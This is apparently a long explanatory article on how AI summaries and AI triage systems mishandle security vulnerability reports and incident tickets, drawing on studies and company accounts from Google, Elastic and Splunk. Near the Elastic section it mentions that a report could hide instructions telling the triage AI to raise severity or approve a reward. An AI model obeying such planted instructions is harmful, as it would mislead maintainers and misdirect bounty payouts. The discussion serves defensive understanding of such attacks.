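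Summaries often lose such conditions because a sentence is shorter and still reads well without them. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. For three of the ten models tested, 26–73% of summaries contained broader conclusions than the original. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. The most common change was to drop a quantity, so that a result about "75% of patients" became one about "patients".

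Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary, though it reduced the problem for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds by 76%. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers also counted milder changes, such as turning "the drug helped" into "the drug helps", so the rates do not apply directly to summaries that drop a vulnerability's preconditions.

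Omissions are still common in newer studies of AI summaries of medical records. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions that a detection tool had found in AI summaries of 25 hospital stays. The summaries averaged 5.6 omissions that at least one clinician confirmed as clinically meaningful. A patient's file contains far more facts than a bug report, so a summary of it can leave out more.

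### The summary repeats a false claim

A different summary keeps the condition:

> `copy_comment()` overflows a 256-byte buffer if its caller passes more than 256 bytes. An attacker can cause this by sending an image with a longer comment, which `img_open()` passes on in full.

The reviewer now knows about the condition but believes an attacker can meet it. They have less reason to look at `read_comment()` than if the summary had said nothing about reachability. This is an inherited error, a false statement in the report that the summary repeats. Comparing the summary with the report would not expose it, because the two agree.

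An assistant that receives only the report can't detect that line 174 is false, and may repeat it. Such statements are common. In the study of 120,918 bug reports, maintainers rejected or corrected a third of the technical claims even in valid reports. The summary may also sound more certain than the evidence allows. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. That study covered one model and one publisher, but a bug report, like an abstract, presents a conclusion and leaves out much of the material that might qualify it, in this case the code.

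Access to the code helps only if the assistant reads the right part. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) analysed 5,896 false alarms from AI tools that search for flaws. In 861 of them (14.6%), the cause was the tool's incomplete view of how functions call each other. An assistant that read only lines 40–45 here would go wrong in the same way. More often, the tool misclassified a particular point in the program, which caused 63% of the false alarms.

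A model can also disregard a check that is in its input. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how ten models explained their verdicts on vulnerable and patched code. One of the most frequent mistakes was ignoring evidence against the verdict, such as an existing check. Lines 73 and 74 are evidence of this kind.

Chromium tells its reviewers never to accept an AI report's claim of reachability without a proof of concept or a stack trace from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. A stack trace lists the function calls that led to a crash. The comment report could satisfy this rule because its program would produce a genuine trace, but only of a crash in the copied function. The reviewer therefore has to check that the trace passes through `img_open()`. Chromium's guide also warns about proofs of concept that directly call functions an attacker can't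 normally reach.

### The summary names the wrong place

The next summary confuses two functions with similar names:

> `read_comment()` in `src/comment.c` (version 2.6) copies an image's comment into a 256-byte buffer, which overflows if the caller passes more than 256 bytes.

The reviewer opens `read_comment()`, finds a length check and no 256-byte buffer, and rejects the report as fabricated. The verdict happens to be right, but nobody has looked at `copy_comment()`. If another function in the file had called `copy_comment()` without limiting the length, the reviewer would have dismissed a real vulnerability. The reporter receives an answer to a claim they never made and will probably write back.

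This is a wrong-location error. It is also an introduced error, meaning a false statement that was not in the report. If the report had named the wrong function, this would be an inherited error instead.

A wrong version number can mislead the reviewer in the opposite direction. Suppose the maintainers had added the 128-byte limit in version 2.6. If the summary gave the version as 2.5, the reviewer would check code without the limit and confirm a flaw that the current release doesn't have.

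Names strongly influence how models read code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed functions and variables without changing what the programs did. When the new names came from unrelated code, the models often described what the names suggested rather than what the program did. Most of the models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and the experiment tested misleading names rather than similar ones. Still, the result shows why a model might pick a function whose name fits the report without checking what the function does.

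Models also identify the right function but the wrong line. In one example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless `sprintf` call and praised the `strncpy` call that caused it. A developer following that explanation would probably repair the wrong line. Across the ten models, 30.3% of the correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation of the cause. *BLAgent* (2026), which tested automated bug repair, found that in 26.6% of failures, the model had identified the right function but not the right lines.

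A wrong location can be worse than none. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), three models repaired an average of 46.3 vulnerabilities without being told which lines were at fault. They repaired 54.3 when given precise line locations and 42.7 when given imprecise ones. People might recover from a wrong location more easily than those models did, but they would still lose time.

Identifying which versions a vulnerability affects is hard even for specialised tools. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, tested 12 tools on 1,128 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, including curl and the Linux kernel. No tool named exactly the right versions for more than 45% of them. The people who prepared the correct answers needed about half an hour for each vulnerability, and two experienced annotators initially disagreed on 12%. An assistant that hasn't done comparable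 work can only guess the affected versions or copy the reporter's list.

### Why fluent text hides gaps

All three summaries are short and clear, and a reviewer couldn't spot a problem from their wording alone. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked people to rate summaries by human writers and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but the GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. A reader who judges summaries by how well they read would therefore sometimes prefer a less informative one.

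A second model asked to check the summary catches added or altered information much better than it catches omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI checkers transcripts of medical consultations and notes based on them, with an intact version of each flawed note. The checkers scored the flawed note below the intact one in 79–94% of cases when it contained added or altered information, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing (guessing would give 50%).

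Fox and colleagues think the open question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of their two methods found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. Both methods failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. Physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be specific to AI checkers.

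Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source. To test whether a summary includes the 256-byte condition, their method would replace "256" in the report with another number and measure how probable a language model finds the same summary before and after:

effect of the fact = average log-probability of the summary's words given the original report − the same average given the altered report

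Changing the number should make the summary less probable if it states the condition, and should have little effect if it doesn't. When one summary covered a fact and another omitted it, the method ranked them correctly 76–83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best alternative that looked only at the text. But accuracy fell to about 60% after the researchers adjusted for the effect of rewording the source. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, and a reviewer who already knows that the caller's length matters can just look for it in the summary.

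### Tying each claim to a line

An assistant with access to the code could produce this instead:

| Claim in the report | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `copy_comment()` copies `len` bytes into a 256-byte buffer without a check | `src/comment.c`, lines 42–43 | Confirmed by reading |
| The buffer overflows if the caller passes more than 256 bytes | Lines 42–43 | Confirmed by reading |
| `img_open()` passes comments of up to 65,535 bytes on in full | The only call is on line 75; lines 73–74 limit the length to 128 | Contradicted |
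| The attached program crashes | It contains its own copy of the function and does not use `img_open()` | Not run |
| Other versions | The report names only 2.6 | Not checked |

The reviewer opens lines 71–76, sees the limit, and can reject the claimed vulnerability within a few minutes. The last row also shows the maintainers what to look up next, which is whether an earlier release lacked the limit, because its users might be at risk.

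This format helps prevent omissions because every claim needs a row, and a claim about reachability needs a path through the code. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score based on a similar idea. A claim of memory corruption might depend on four conditions: the attacker's data enters through a public entry point, it reaches the dangerous operation without an effective check, the attack works under realistic preconditions, and the buffer is too small. The score is the share of conditions for which the text gives concrete evidence. The 300-line comment report gives such evidence only for the buffer's size, so it would score one out of four.

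Requiring a model to show its path also seems to improve its answers. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had AI agents judge, without running the code, whether two patches had the same effect. The agents' accuracy rose from 78% to 88% when they had to state their premises and trace the execution before reaching a conclusion.

But a line reference can be wrong or irrelevant. Arafat (2025), in *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension*, gives an example of the model Code Llama citing lines 800–850 of a file that ended at line 664. Arafat's system catches this by automatically checking that each cited range overlaps with code it has retrieved. The check confirms that the lines exist but not that they support the claim. If a summary wrongly cited line 43 as evidence that `img_open()` passes on long comments, the check would still accept the reference. The reviewer still has to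 open the lines on which the verdict depends, though a precise reference makes this quick.

### How small risks add up

A summary can be right about nearly every claim and still often contain an error. As an illustration, suppose a report makes 12 claims that matter, and each one independently has a 0.97 probability of surviving intact in the summary. The probability that all 12 survive is

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

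About 31% of summaries would then have at least one damaged claim. In a batch of 45 reports, the size of curl's November batch, that would be about 14 summaries. For all the claims to survive in 95% of summaries, each claim would need about a 99.6% chance of surviving.

The 0.97 is invented, unlike the error rates Google measured in AI summaries of security incidents. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If errors tend to occur together, for example because the assistant misunderstood the whole report, more summaries will be free of them. With a 3% risk of error per claim, the share of summaries with no errors could range from 64%, if no summary had more than one error, to 97%, if errors always occurred together.

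Damage to many of the claims would not change the verdict. A reviewer of the comment report needs the condition about the caller, but not the maximum comment length that the file format allows. The calculation doesn't show which claim will be lost, so a reviewer who relies on a summary should at least check the claims that would change the verdict.

### Asking for the prompt

The report may already be a summary. Mikaël Barbero argues in the Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* that when an AI agent finds a flaw, the report is often only the agent's account of its own work. That account can omit uncertainty and failed attempts, and present guesses as facts. If the agent's findings are condensed twice, and each claim has the same 0.97 probability of surviving each time, all 12 claims survive only about 48% of the time.

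Barbero therefore wants projects to ask for the prompt (the instructions that started the analysis). He also wants them to ask for the model and its version, the context it received, the exact version of the code, the tools it could use, any independent verification, and the effort spent, including repeated runs. He still considers reproduction steps useful for AI-assisted findings, but no longer sufficient.

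Suppose the prompt behind the comment report was "Find ten vulnerabilities in this library." A reviewer would have reason to suspect an invented precondition, since a quota pushes the model to report something. But the reviewer could not learn from the prompt whether `read_comment()` limits the length. The list of context might be more useful. If it showed that the agent had received only lines 40–45, the reviewer would know that nobody had examined the caller. The reviewer would learn from the statement about verification that the test program had never opened an image.

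A prompt is also a poor replacement for a reproducer. *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (2025) warns that the same prompt can produce markedly different outputs, which makes results hard to replicate. A maintainer who reran the finder's prompt might get no finding even though the flaw exists, or might get the same false claim about `img_open()` again.

There may not be a single prompt to send. Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days* describes a system that found previously unknown vulnerabilities by dividing the search into stages, each with a fresh context and its own prompt. A complete record of such a search could be much longer than the report, so the reviewer would need a summary of that too. Reporters could also tidy up their prompts or leave out failed runs, and a maintainer would be unlikely to notice.

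Ding and colleagues similarly object that watermarks and digital signatures show where a report came from, not whether it is true. The prompt doesn't show whether a report is true either, since a careless prompt can uncover a real vulnerability and a careful one can produce a false report.

Barbero's list is still worth using, but the prompt can wait until a maintainer has a reason to ask for it. The exact version of the code and the account of what the reporter verified help with nearly every report and take only a few lines. The context is most useful when a claim depends on code that the agent may not have seen. For the comment report, the maintainers could ask for an image that crashes `img_open()`, and the finder would not be able to make one.

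## Google's experiment with AI summaries of security incidents

The comment report shows how a summary can mislead a reviewer, but not how often AI summaries contain such errors. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) measured this for a related kind of document in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*. Between July and December 2024, 18 security analysts at Google judged and edited AI summaries of 50 real security incidents. Twelve of them had at least ten years' experience with such incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time, wrote the summaries.

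### How an incident ticket compares with a vulnerability report

When an alarm goes off at Google or an employee reports a suspicious email, an analyst opens a ticket and records the investigation in it. In one example from the study, the ticket's comments begin with a spike in a cloud server's network traffic. Later comments record that someone had logged in with a weak password and installed malware, and that the owner deleted the server. After the investigation, an analyst summarizes the ticket in a few sentences for colleagues, auditors and lawyers.

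In an incident ticket, as in a long vulnerability report, the important facts are scattered among many unimportant ones. The reader needs to know how the attacker got in, what they could do and how serious the incident was. Tickets can also contain hypotheses that turned out to be false, because analysts write them down as they go.

A reviewer can check a vulnerability report by opening the function or running the reproducer, and may discover that the report is wrong. An incident ticket can't be checked this way because nobody can rerun an intrusion, so the experiment treated the ticket as the truth. The analysts could therefore spot facts the summary left out and errors it introduced, but the study did not measure errors the summary copied from the ticket. If the source were a doubtful vulnerability report, copied errors would come on top of the study's error rates. The summary also only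 had to pass on a verdict the investigators had already reached, whereas a reviewer reads a vulnerability report to reach one.

### Unaided AI summaries against human ones

In the first part of the experiment, 15 analysts read tickets and chose the better of two summaries, labelled only A and B. One was the AI's, and the other was the original that an analyst had written in 2022 or 2023. The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They also explained each choice, and the researchers sorted the explanations:

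| Quality | Problem with the AI summary | AI summary better than the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Factual accuracy | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
| Conciseness | 35 (17%) | 23 (11%) |
| Readability | 5 (2%) | 29 (14%) |

The analysts praised the AI summaries for including relevant details slightly more often than they criticised them for omitting some. The originals also left out details, such as how an attacker got in. The AI and human summaries differed much more clearly in accuracy. The analysts found fault with the facts in 42% of the AI summaries they saw and 4% of the human ones. One analyst complained of "hallucinations" in a summary that a person had written.

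Some of the AI's errors made an incident look milder than it was. One summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it could run, but the malware's first stage had run. Another error made a compromised machine seem more important than it was by implying that it was running a machine-learning model. The AI also gave an incident's codename as the name of the malware, and invented follow-up work, such as a project owner improving security measures.

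The omissions could matter just as much. One AI summary of a leaked-key incident left out that investigators had found no evidence that anyone had used the key. Without that fact, a reader can't tell whether the leak led to a break-in, just as a reviewer can't judge a vulnerability without knowing its preconditions.

The AI summaries did worst on malware incidents. Analysts preferred the human summary in 79% of those comparisons and noted missing details in 62%. For phishing incidents, they were almost evenly divided. Vulnerability reports are probably more like malware incidents than phishing ones, because their verdicts also depend on technical details.

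The prompt explains some of the omissions, because Google asked for two or three sentences for a junior colleague, without technical words or code. A reviewer would ask for the function, the version and the preconditions, so the 35% is a poor guide to what a summary of a vulnerability report would omit. The prompt explains the inaccuracies less well, because Google also told the model to stick to facts and make no assumptions.

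The 42% may understate how many summaries contained an error, because the analysts only had to justify a preference and might not have mentioned every mistake. In the second part of the experiment, where they had to correct the AI's text, they reported fixing at least a minor factual error in 44 of 75 drafts (59%). They added at least a little detail to 54 (72%).

Such rates don't require a model that is usually wrong. Suppose each summary makes eight claims, and errors are independent. If 58% of summaries have no inaccuracy, the probability that any one claim is right is

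0.58^(1/8) ≈ 0.93

Under the stricter count, in which only 41% of summaries are free of errors, the chance that each claim is correct is about 0.89. Eight claims is a guess at how many fit into three sentences, but both results are below the 0.97 assumed for each of the 12 claims in the earlier illustration.

### Starting from an AI draft or a blank page

In the second part of the experiment, 15 analysts wrote summaries of incidents they hadn't seen before. Each was assigned ten incidents, half with an AI draft to edit and half with a blank space to write in. They produced 142 summaries, 75 of them by editing AI drafts.

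Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, 19% less than the 310 seconds it took to write from scratch, but with so few summaries the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.208). Both times include reading the ticket, which Kramer and colleagues suspect took up most of the work, though they could not time reading and writing separately. If they are right, the draft sped up the smaller part of the job, as a summary does for a reviewer who spends most of their time checking.

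Google (2024) reported a much larger saving from an earlier trial, in which AI drafts cut the time per summary by 51%. The company estimated that a thorough summary could take a person nearly an hour, so there was far more writing time to save than in the later experiment. Security staff in the trial also rated AI summaries 10% higher than human ones. Google doesn't say whether the staff compared the summaries with the incident records. If they didn't, they could have missed a well-written false statement. Google still required a person to review every draft.

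The typical edit in the later experiment changed 27% of the draft, or about 85 characters. One draft included only the facts that an intruder had compromised a cloud project and that the affected machine had been shut down and deleted. The analyst added the name of the malware and the likely way in, a weak administrator password on a machine that allowed remote logins. About a quarter of the drafts needed almost no changes, but analysts discarded others and started again. Analysts found editing easier than starting from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

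Thirteen analysts then answered a survey about their experience. Seven preferred working from AI drafts, five preferred a blank page and one had no preference. On quality, they split five to five, and three saw no difference. Those who disliked the drafts mostly objected to the effort of checking them for false statements. One analyst valued writing the summary as a chance to step back and confirm that the investigation had answered all its original questions, a chance that a ready-made draft could take away.

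### Why the edited drafts did well

In the last part, two analysts new to the experiment compared each of the 75 edited drafts with the original human summary of the same incident. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of the 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the original in 17 (11%), and rated them equal in the other 17. In the first part, analysts had preferred the unedited AI text to the same originals only 39% of the time. The first part had different judges and didn't allow ties, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

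The editors could correct the drafts because they had the whole ticket in front of them and were told to produce a complete, factually correct and concise text. The model often included details that the original author had left out, and an editor could keep those while removing the model's false statements. The edited drafts had a median length of 345 characters, compared with 264 for the originals.

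The AI drafts may not account for all of the improvement. The original writers had produced their summaries during ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors knew they were taking part in a study of summaries. The summaries written from scratch in the second part would have made a fairer comparison, because the same analysts wrote them under the same conditions. The final comparison didn't include them, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the drafts and how much came from a second, careful attempt.

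The 77% also measures preference, not accuracy. Kramer and colleagues did not count the errors that remained after editing, and they warn that tired analysts may let some through. The editors were much less enthusiastic about the drafts than the two judges were about the edited versions. The editors may have overestimated the danger of false statements, or noticed problems that the judges didn't.

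### A reviewer who reads only the summary

A reviewer who reads an AI summary instead of the report gets something like the unaided summaries from the first part but, unlike the editors, doesn't have the document that let the analysts find the mistakes. If the 2024 rates applied to a batch the size of curl's 45 reports, about 19 summaries would contain an inaccuracy and 16 would lack an important detail, with some having both problems. Reviewers could rarely identify these summaries by poor writing, since the analysts complained about the AI's readability in only 2% of comparisons.

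Not all of these errors would lead to a wrong verdict. A maintainer could believe without harm that a project owner was "working to improve security measures". The study has no count of errors that would have changed a decision, so 42% can't be read as the share of incidents that someone reading the summaries would misjudge.

The experiment gives more support to having one person read the whole report and correct an AI summary for everyone else. If four team members need to know what a report claims, and each takes 15 minutes to read it, the team spends an hour. If one person reads it and spends five minutes correcting an AI summary, which the other three each read in a minute, the team spends 23 minutes. This could help a project like curl, where several people usually take part in triage. It would do little for a maintainer who works alone, because the first reader saves almost no time.

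The corrected summary would be faithful to the report, but it would repeat any of the report's errors, like the one in the comment report, unless the editor also checked the code.

### What newer models change

The error rates were measured on a small model from 2024. Kramer and colleagues note that Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 were not yet available, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with a newer model. Tests on other technical texts suggest that the strongest models now make fewer false statements but still leave out important facts.

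The best result for accuracy comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which tested models on questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false or distorted statements in 75 long answers. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, which is far below 42%. Two smaller models did slightly worse, with errors in two answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven from GPT-5 Nano. Answering a question is easier than writing a summary in one respect, because the question specifies what to look for.

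Omissions followed a different pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most information of the four models, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the least. Choosing the model with the fewest false statements could therefore mean accepting more omissions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the 25 hospital summaries in *OmitEHR*. In 24 of them, both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission. But the clinicians often disagreed about what belonged in a summary, and they agreed on only about half of the omissions that either one confirmed. The study also included no decoys, such as facts that the summary already covered, so it can't show whether the clinicians confirmed omissions too readily. Reviewers of a vulnerability report might disagree less, because a missing precondition can change the verdict.

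*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries of patient records. The comments mentioned 46 omissions and only five false statements. Although the paper is recent, the summaries came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is older than the model in Google's experiment. Even this older model appeared to omit far more than it invented, but the physicians were giving feedback on a tool and may not have checked every statement, so they could have missed false ones. One of the five false statements changed a "severe" heart condition to a "moderate" one. The same error in a vulnerability summary could lead a security team to give a serious flaw too low a priority.

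Mozilla's bug reports are the closest documents in these tests to vulnerability reports. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, condensed 80 of them into steps to reproduce, actual behaviour and expected behaviour. Information was missing in 47.9% of cases, and 12.3% contained something fabricated. The length limit of 90 or 180 tokens (word fragments) must have forced some of the omissions. The researchers told the model to write "Not specified" where the report gave no information, which may have reduced fabrication by giving it an alternative to guessing.

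Better models still make false statements in some kinds of summary. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one person scored 51 pairs of AI summaries of clinical trials on a scale from one to three, where three meant fully faithful. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55. That person may have been unusually strict, but the result is a reason not to assume that 0 in 75 holds everywhere. Progress is also hard to measure with older tests. Vectara, which ranks models by how often their summaries add unsupported statements, built a harder test after the leading models scored close together at the top of its first one.

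People also still prefer human summaries in direct comparisons. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and other recent models, readers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66–90% of cases. That is more one-sided than the 61% at Google, despite the newer models. But it doesn't show that models have got worse, because the texts included novels, news and European Union law rather than security records, and the human authors included professionals and subject experts who were not rushing to close a ticket.

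The way a tool uses a model may matter as much as the choice of model. In *DeepFaith*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) used LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, to generate reports on simulated cyberattacks. When they gave it loosely organised evidence, 32% of the claims in its reports were unsupported. That share fell to 8% when they put the evidence into labelled fields, instructed the model to use nothing else, and had software compare each claim with the evidence afterwards.

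Their software rejects a report and requests a new one if fewer than 80% of its claims have support. In their worked example, a report passes with 83%, so about one claim in six can be unsupported in an accepted report. The evidence comes from an automated detection system. If that system misidentifies the attack, a report that repeats the mistake scores 100%.

These newer studies make Google's 42% out of date as an estimate for a leading model, although no one has measured the current rate on incident tickets. They give no similar reason to think that omissions have become rare. A more accurate draft would probably not add much to the small time saving, because analysts would still have to read the ticket before vouching for the summary.

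Rarer errors are also harder for an editor to guard against. At an error rate of 42%, an editor finds a mistake in almost every second draft and has good reason to keep checking, but many editors would stop looking if the rate were 4%, or one draft in 25. Kramer and colleagues suggest that organisations have analysts recheck a sample of finished summaries. At a 4% error rate, the analysts would have to recheck 74 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one with an error.

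## Elastic, Splunk and GitHub: letting AI read the reports first

The analysts at Google read each ticket in full before they corrected its AI summary. Some companies have gone further and let an AI system investigate a vulnerability report before any engineer opens it. The system compares the report's claims with the information it has about the product, sometimes runs the reproducer, and proposes a verdict. If this works, engineers spend less time both reading and checking reports.

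Such a system can let a bad report through, which wastes some of a reviewer's time, though the reviewer will usually notice. It can also reject a report of a real vulnerability, and then perhaps nobody looks at the report again and the flaw stays in the software. The companies that run these systems have published little about how often the systems reject reports of real vulnerabilities, and most of the available figures come from companies describing their own products or programmes.

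### One report's path through Elastic's system

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine for large collections of data, and pays people who report flaws in its products through HackerOne. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, more than 1,390 reports arrived in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to review a typical one. At that pace, reviewing them all would take 27 to 53 hours a week, mostly on reports that Elastic ends up closing as harmless or irrelevant.

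Suppose someone reports that an attacker could make Elasticsearch send web requests to any address, including servers inside a company's network, a flaw called server-side request forgery. HackerOne's AI looks at the report first, and Elastic's system picks it up only if that AI marks it as worth validating.

The system then starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shuts down after 30 minutes. On it, Anthropic's model Claude extracts the report's claims about the product, the version, the type of flaw and the impact. Claude then checks whether Elastic still supports that version and whether the behaviour is a security problem. Several Elasticsearch features send web requests by design, so Elastic's rules count a report about such requests as valid only if the attacker gets around a restriction, such as the list of permitted addresses, or if someone without administrator rights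 can trigger requests they shouldn't be able to.

The rules also include Elastic's past acceptance rate for each type of report, which is below 10% for some types and above 50% for others. Claude applies a higher standard of evidence to types with low rates.

Elastic considers the next stage the most important. Claude has to work out who the attacker would realistically be, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the attack needs a setting that is off by default. These questions would catch most of the invented preconditions that Hellkamp complains about. Claude then scores the severity and recommends reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking the reporter for more information.

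Claude then does a second review, starting from the original report and reaching its own conclusion before it sees the first analysis. Elastic added checks because early versions of the system had adopted the report's wording without verifying it in more than 30% of analyses. In tests, the second review found problems such as an inflated severity score in roughly 15% of cases. If Claude rejects the first conclusion altogether, the system stops and shows both conclusions to an engineer.

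About 70% of reports fail at the analysis stage. If the web-request report passes and Claude recommends a test, a larger virtual machine installs the Elastic products involved and carries out the reporter's steps. Those steps come from a stranger and might attack the machine that runs them, so Elastic cuts the test program off from the internet and discards the machine afterwards. Reproduction confirms the finding about half the time. The other attempts either fail, often because the reporter tested an old version, or show that the software was working as intended.

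Finally, the system posts its analysis as an internal comment on HackerOne, and an engineer decides what to do. The AI can't answer the reporter or open an issue itself. This matters because a report could contain hidden instructions telling the AI, for example, to raise the severity or approve a reward. Elastic says analyzing a typical report costs about $2.

### What 85% agreement leaves open

Elastic tested the system on 764 past reports, and its decisions matched the engineers' 85% of the time. That may overstate its accuracy on new reports, because Elastic tuned the system's rules on all 3,317 of its past reports, which probably include the 764. HackerOne's filter may also remove the easiest rejections before they reach Elastic's system. The system had been handling incoming reports for several weeks when Elastic described it, but the company had not yet published the system's accuracy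 on them.

The 85% also combines bad reports that the system accepted with real ones that it rejected. Elastic gives slightly more detail for a sample of 300 reports that it used for tuning. Over five rounds, agreement with the engineers rose from 75% to 84%. The system's precision, meaning the share of its acceptances that the engineers had also accepted, rose from 52% to 68%. How many real reports it rejected depends on how many the sample contained, which Elastic doesn't give. All three rows of this table fit the published figures:

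| Real reports among the 300 | Real reports rejected | Bad reports accepted | Share of real reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37 | 11 | 62% |
| 75 | 24 | 24 | 32% |
| 90 | 11 | 37 | 12% |

A system with 84% agreement could therefore be losing one real report in eight or more than half of them.

When Elastic ran the system on its full history of reports, it found that the AI was rejecting real reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a website run a script in another user's browser. The problem hadn't shown up in the 300-report sample because some types of flaw were underrepresented there. Elastic added examples of past decisions and adjusted the system's thresholds, but it hasn't published how many real cross-site scripting reports the system still rejects.

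The test doesn't support Elastic's claim that the system handles most of the volume and the remaining 15%, the ambiguous cases, go straight to people. The 15% are the cases where the system disagreed with the engineers, and nobody knows in advance whether a new report will be one of them. The second review sends some doubtful reports to an engineer, but a report that both reviews misjudge in the same way goes through without a warning.

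Elastic also argues that the model's mistakes affect efficiency and not safety, because a person makes the final decision. That depends on how carefully the person checks the report. Elastic wants engineers to decide in minutes, and an engineer who simply agrees with a persuasive rejection has hardly checked the report. Elastic itself says that a report describing a flaw as critical sways people as well as models, and a model's verdict could sway people in the same way.

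Elastic has not measured how long engineers now take per report. If the analysis cut each decision to ten minutes, the 1,390 reports would take about 230 hours instead of 695 to 1,390. Elastic also has an interest in the result, since it built the system partly to test its own workflow product.

### Why a verdict needs product knowledge

Splunk, which sells software for searching and monitoring computer logs, has a similar system. Gabriel Nitu, who built it, argues in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that a general model can summarise a report but can't reliably judge one. A summary needs only what is in the report, while a verdict also depends on which behaviour is intended, which configurations Splunk supports, and which bugs it already knows about. Nitu thinks a stronger model wouldn't solve this, because it would reason better but still not know those facts.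 He compares this to giving a new engineer a vulnerability report and hiding the documentation.

The Splunk system needs evidence to reject a report. It can mark a report as a duplicate only if both reports share the same root cause and affect the same operation. It can reject a report because the software is working as designed only if the documentation, code, configuration or a test confirms this. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the case stays open. Elastic's rules make it harder to accept types of report that are rarely valid, so a valid report of one of those types probably has a better chance at Splunk.

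Nitu used to need two or three hours for a typical report, and five or six for a complex one. In his own testing, the system was up to 20 times faster. At best, it would propose a verdict on a typical report in six to nine minutes, not counting the time a person spends reviewing the evidence. Elastic's baseline of 30 to 60 minutes is much lower, so the two companies may be counting different work.

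Nitu gives no accuracy rate and distrusts claims such as "99% confidence" unless someone defines which cases they cover and what the right answers were. Instead, he tracks changed verdicts, reopened cases and wrongly identified duplicates. Reopened cases would reveal real reports that the system rejected, but only where a reporter objected and persuaded someone to look again.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much extra knowledge helps. With only the text of each report, GPT-5 had missed most of the invalid ones and rejected 9% of the valid ones. The test set contained about six times as many valid reports as invalid ones, so two thirds of the reports GPT-5 rejected were valid.

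The researchers then gave GPT-5 more information about one type of report, in which software reveals data that it shouldn't. In one version of the test, GPT-5 also received the list of websites and products that the programme covered. In another, it received up to three similar past reports with their outcomes and, for the invalid ones, the reason for rejection. The next table applies the measured rates to an invented queue of 1,000 reports, of which 200 are real:

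| Added information | Bad reports rejected (of 800) | Real reports rejected (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 234 | 26 |
| List of what the programme covers | 266 | 46 |
| Similar past reports | 685 | 22 |
| Both | 690 | 42 |

With past reports to draw on, the filter would leave reviewers 293 reports to read instead of 740 and lose slightly fewer real ones. But the list of covered products made GPT-5 reject many more real reports, perhaps because such lists are too general to help with particular cases. Nitu is right that knowledge matters, but a company can't assume that each added source makes its filter safer.

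The gain from past reports may be smaller in practice. In the researchers' example, the new report cited the retrieved one, but a new kind of flaw would have no such precedent. Even with past reports, GPT-5 rejected 11% of the valid reports. Newer models may do better.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

Senders can also use AI to filter findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of unchecked AI findings and privately sent 99 checked reports to six open-source projects. At most about 5% of the findings became reports. Each project received an average of 16 or 17, compared with the 45 that curl got in a single email.

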